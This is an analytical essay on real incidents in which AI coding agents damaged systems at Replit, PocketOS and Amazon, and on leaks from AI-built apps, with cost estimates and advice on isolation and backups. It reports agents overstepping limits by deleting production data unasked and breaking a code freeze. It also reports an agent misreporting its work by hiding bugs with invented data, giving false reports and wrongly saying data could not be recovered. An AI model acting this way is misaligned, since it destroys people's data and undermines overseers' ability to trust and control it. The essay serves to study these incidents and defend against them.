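The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) traces Lemkin's almost daily posts about the project. On 12 July he described building a prototype in a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with invented data and false reports, and then he found that it had deleted the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

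Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing without his permission. By SaaStr's count, he wrote eleven of his warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. When he tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

According to Fortune, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model generated that explanation when Lemkin asked for one, so it may not describe what caused the deletion. The agent also wrote that he couldn't recover the data. He believed this until the next day, when he tried Replit's rollback feature and got everything back.

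The agent deleted the records with a command, so there was no diff to review. A separate development database would have been enough to protect them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company began introducing one that weekend.

Under Replit's current rules, the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. If it adds or removes a column during development, Replit applies that change to production only when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags anything that could delete data, lets the user try the app on a converted copy of the live data, and asks for approval. Isolation therefore gives the user a chance to review changes that the agent could once make immediately. The user still has to read them, because if they don't confirm that a "new" column is a renamed old one, Replit drops the old column's data.

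The separation took a while to reach every app. When users copied an older app, the copy kept the original's database address, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, eleven months after Lemkin's accident.

The Stack (2025) argued that the Replit incident had received too much attention. It called "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project and pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature. The incident did little lasting damage. PocketOS, by contrast, had paying customers who needed their data the next morning.

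### PocketOS, April 2026

The deletion at PocketOS took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, the founder, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on Saturday and wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". News reports often date it to the Saturday, as Leib (2026) does in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

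The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. A volume is the unit of storage in which the hosting company Railway keeps a customer's data. The agent sent Railway a single request, using the token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and Railway carried it out at once. The volume contained the production database and its backups, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

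On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

On Sunday, Crane said he had been in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and had his data back. Cooper says restoring it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company had been keeping disaster backups at another site all along, but that the deletion made them look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came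 back apparently in full. PocketOS and its customers therefore suffered a weekend of disruption, not the permanent loss of three months of bookings described in the first reports.

The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, but this didn't protect production because the token worked in both. There was also no diff to review. A permission prompt might have helped, since the request contained the word "volumeDelete". But the request identified the volume only by a string of characters, so a developer could have read it carefully and still assumed it meant the staging volume.

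Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within a project, but that PocketOS had created one with access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's screens made this an easy mistake. But the token types he lists mainly limit where a token works, not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

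It would also have been enough for PocketOS to keep the token off any machine the agent used, or for Railway to delay the deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface the agent used had no delay. Railway added one within days of the accident. Developers can check for such a delay before choosing a host.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

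Accounts of the third accident conflict. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cites four people familiar with the matter, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let AI resolve problems without intervening, and that the resulting outages were small but foreseeable.

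Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026, in which it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said AI was not the cause. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon called it brief without giving its length, and said no customer had asked about it. It also said the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

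Both sides' accounts are consistent with overly broad permissions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it pushes a change, but here it had its operator's permissions, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. If so, the agent's access let it skip Amazon's review step. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion, whether the engineer or Kiro made the mistake.

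Amazon responded with several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This is a form of isolation rather than code review, because a colleague who approves access decides what somebody can reach and may not read any code. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't defined a "peer" or said whether the rule covered an agent's access. Two developers could adopt such a rule, but a developer working alone has no one else to approve access, which is also why they can't separate duties.

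Several outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 were separate from the Kiro accident, although news reports often mention them together. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one in which more than 22,000 people reported problems. The Financial Times linked some of the incidents to changes made with AI. In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one incident had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki. It said that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that AWS was not involved. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, a different rule from the peer review that followed the Kiro accident.

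### When the fault was in the code

In all three accidents, the agent's access mattered rather than a diff. In other cases, the diff mattered instead. Moonwell, a service that lends cryptocurrency against deposits, lost money in February 2026 because of a pull request that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The change affected an oracle, the program that gives Moonwell the value of a borrower's deposit.

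One of the accepted coins, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 times as much as another coin, ether. The oracle should have multiplied that ratio by the dollar price of ether. Instead it reported the ratio as the dollar price, so a coin worth about $2,200 appeared to be worth $1.12. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH when Moonwell's system liquidated their deposits, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt. At the correct price, those coins were worth about $2.4 million.

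An agent sandbox wouldn't have prevented this error, because the agent only had to write code to cause it. A single comparison with the coin's market price would have caught it. The software developer Mikko Ohtamaa pointed out that nobody had written a test for whether the price was plausible, and that such tests catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Moonwell noticed the error and restricted new borrowing, but correcting the price required a five-day vote and waiting period. Liquidations continued during that delay, although a mandatory delay would have saved PocketOS's database. Moonwell had suffered two other oracle failures in the previous six months, after a market crash and a hack at another service, so it needed better price checks with or without AI.

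Moonwell held around $90 million, far more than most small products handle. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is closer to the work of a solo developer. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) recounts that Moltbook's founder said he hadn't written a line of the code himself. The security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database let anyone read and change its contents, including 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Anyone who found the flaw could have posted as any agent on the site.

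Limiting the coding agent's access would not have protected that database, because the published product exposed it. Someone could have found this before launch by trying to read the data without logging in. On the booking site, the equivalent check is to log out and try to open another guest's booking, which takes about a minute and doesn't require reading any code.

Surveys suggest that Moltbook was not unusual. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that researchers examined 159,041 apps built with Lovable, another service that generates apps from written requests, and found about 4,000, or one in forty, leaking private data. The leaks included passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. The security company RedAccess found about 5,000 collections of sensitive company information among about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and files. Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build*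 reports that more than 35,000 apps built with that tool were open without a login, and that many contained customer data.

Some of these exposures came from a sharing setting, not faulty code. RedAccess's chief executive said the apps he studied were public by default. A reviewer might miss such a setting when reading the diff but would notice it by opening the finished app in a browser that isn't logged in.

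### What gets into the record

Researchers had to search for most of these leaks. People notice a deletion because the product stops working and somebody has to explain why. Crane's post described a nine-second deletion, a written "confession" from the agent and stranded customers, and it drew more than 6.8 million views within days. Lemkin already had an audience and was posting as events unfolded. A discount code that never expires doesn't attract that kind of attention, and the hotel may never notice it.

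Collections of accidents that rely on the press share this bias. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes The Register's article among its reports on Lemkin's case. Any count based on such a catalogue will contain too many sudden deletions and too few slow faults, which makes isolation look more important than it is.

Blame is also harder to assign when the harm comes through code an agent wrote. An agent's log shows the command it used to delete a database, but when a site miscalculates a tax, people may not know or care whether an agent wrote the faulty line. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) includes the explicit mention of an AI system as co-author among its reasons for listing the case. Without that credit, people might have taken Moonwell's loss for the result of an ordinary programming error.

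Some harmful actions also go unrecorded. The public learned of the Kiro interruption about two months later, and only because employees talked to a newspaper. A solo developer who loses a practice database, or quietly restores a live one, has little reason to tell anyone. The record also omits most accidents that safeguards prevented, whether a reviewer rejected a bad change or a sandbox blocked a command. It helps explain how accidents happen, but it can't show which kind harms small teams more.

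### An illustrative comparison

A developer can instead estimate the two kinds of loss for their own product. The numbers below are invented examples for a product that has live customer data and where most coding mistakes are easy to fix.

Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a year and 20 of them (2%) contain a serious fault. If review catches 60% of those, 8 get through, and at $500 each they cost $4,000 a year. The 60% is close to the share of their own coding mistakes that trained programmers caught by review in small exercises, but the other numbers are guesses.

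Suppose the agents also run 50,000 commands a year and one in 100,000 is destructive, an average of one every two years. If each destructive command costs $100,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. A boundary that keeps the agents away from live data, so that a destructive command costs only $500 to repair, reduces the expected loss to $250 a year.

| Safeguards | Yearly loss through the code | Yearly loss through actions | Total |
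|---|---|---|---|
| Review catches 60%, no boundary | $4,000 | $50,000 | $54,000 |
| Review catches 80%, no boundary | $2,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Review catches 60%, with a boundary | $4,000 | $250 | $4,250 |
| Review catches 80%, with a boundary | $2,000 | $250 | $2,250 |

Better review saves $2,000 but does not reduce the $50,000 loss, while the boundary saves $49,750. Once the boundary is in place, faulty code accounts for almost all of the remaining loss, so the developer's next hour is better spent on review.

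The rate of destructive commands is the most uncertain number, because nobody has measured it for small teams. It would have to be about 25 times lower, or one in 2.5 million commands, for the boundary to save only as much as better review. The result depends just as much on the cost of a missed fault. If that cost rose from $500 to about $12,400, the two measures would save the same amount.

Review matters more for other products. In software that handles other people's money, each missed fault might cost $20,000, and Moonwell's single fault cost far more. At $20,000 each, the 8 missed faults would cost $160,000 a year, and catching 80% of faults instead of 60% would save half of that. If the agent also cannot reach live data, a destructive command may cost only the $500 needed to rebuild a practice database. The loss through actions is then only $250, so another boundary would save almost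 nothing.

An average also doesn't show how these losses are distributed. If destructive commands occur independently at an average rate of one every two years, a developer has about a 61% chance of avoiding one in any given year, and could reasonably feel that careful habits were working. Over three years, the chance of at least one is about 78%. Equal average losses also don't necessarily mean equal danger, because a small business may survive eight $500 mistakes a year but not one $100,000 loss.

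### Was each accident a lapse of discipline?

Defenders of self-discipline can reply that a person granted the access in every case. The Daily WTF makes this argument about PocketOS, saying that people, including the PocketOS team, switch off protections that require human approval and see no harm until something eventually goes wrong. Amazon similarly attributes the Kiro interruption to user error.

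Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane could have known. Replit's documentation described the rollback that Lemkin thought impossible. An hour spent listing every credential an agent could read and looking up what each one allowed might have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, and people at SaaStr and Amazon also misjudged how far the access went. Reading diffs more carefully would not have corrected any of these mistakes.

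The companies responded by changing their systems and access rules. Replit separated the databases and Railway delayed deletions. Amazon, which insisted most firmly that human error was the cause, changed how people get access to production instead of just asking engineers to be more careful.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls such accidents tool failures. Writing for the database-tool company Prisma, he mentions other agents that dropped 87 tables after a warning about the database's structure, or deleted a hosted database along with its snapshots. He thinks developers should be able to hand database work to an agent and expect it to be safe. That is a reasonable demand of companies that sell such tools, including Prisma, but until they meet it, a small team still has to find out what its agent can delete.

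### Backups the agent can't delete

Backups can limit the damage from a bad command or a bad change, but they don't prevent either. The agent at PocketOS could destroy the ordinary backups because they were on the same volume as the database. Crane got his data back because Railway's off-site copies survived.

If PocketOS had kept its own nightly copy of its data with another company, under a password no agent could access, Crane could have restored Thursday night's copy on Friday afternoon. The rental firms would have lost less than a day of bookings and had nearly all their records on Saturday morning, without anyone having to reach Railway's chief executive.

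Suppose six hotels on the booking site each take five bookings a day. Restoring last night's copy would lose at most 30 bookings, most of which the developer could probably recover from confirmation emails. Restoring a three-month-old copy would lose about 2,700. In the illustrative comparison, if a nightly copy reduced the cost of a destructive command from $100,000 to $5,000, the expected loss through actions would fall from $50,000 to $2,500 a year, even with no boundary around the agent.

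Backups also limit some harm from faulty code changes. An earlier copy of the data would still contain the attendance records that the script deleted from Meiklejohn's concert app. Teams need older copies as well, for faults that go undetected for weeks. If a bad migration corrupts a few bookings a week and nobody notices for a month, seven nightly copies will all contain the damage.

A backup can't make a leaked passport scan private again, return a borrower's liquidated deposit or recall an email. It also wouldn't have helped much with Kiro, where customers lost the use of a service and no report mentions lost data. A backup of the guests' details would itself need protection from leaks.

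The copy should be in a separate account, and the credential that creates it should not be able to delete older copies. The developer also needs to practise restoring it. Lemkin and Crane both believed their data was gone when it wasn't, Lemkin because the agent told him so and Crane because Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Once a month, the booking site's developer could restore the previous night's copy into the test environment, with the guests' details replaced, to see whether it works and how long the hotels would have to wait for a restore.
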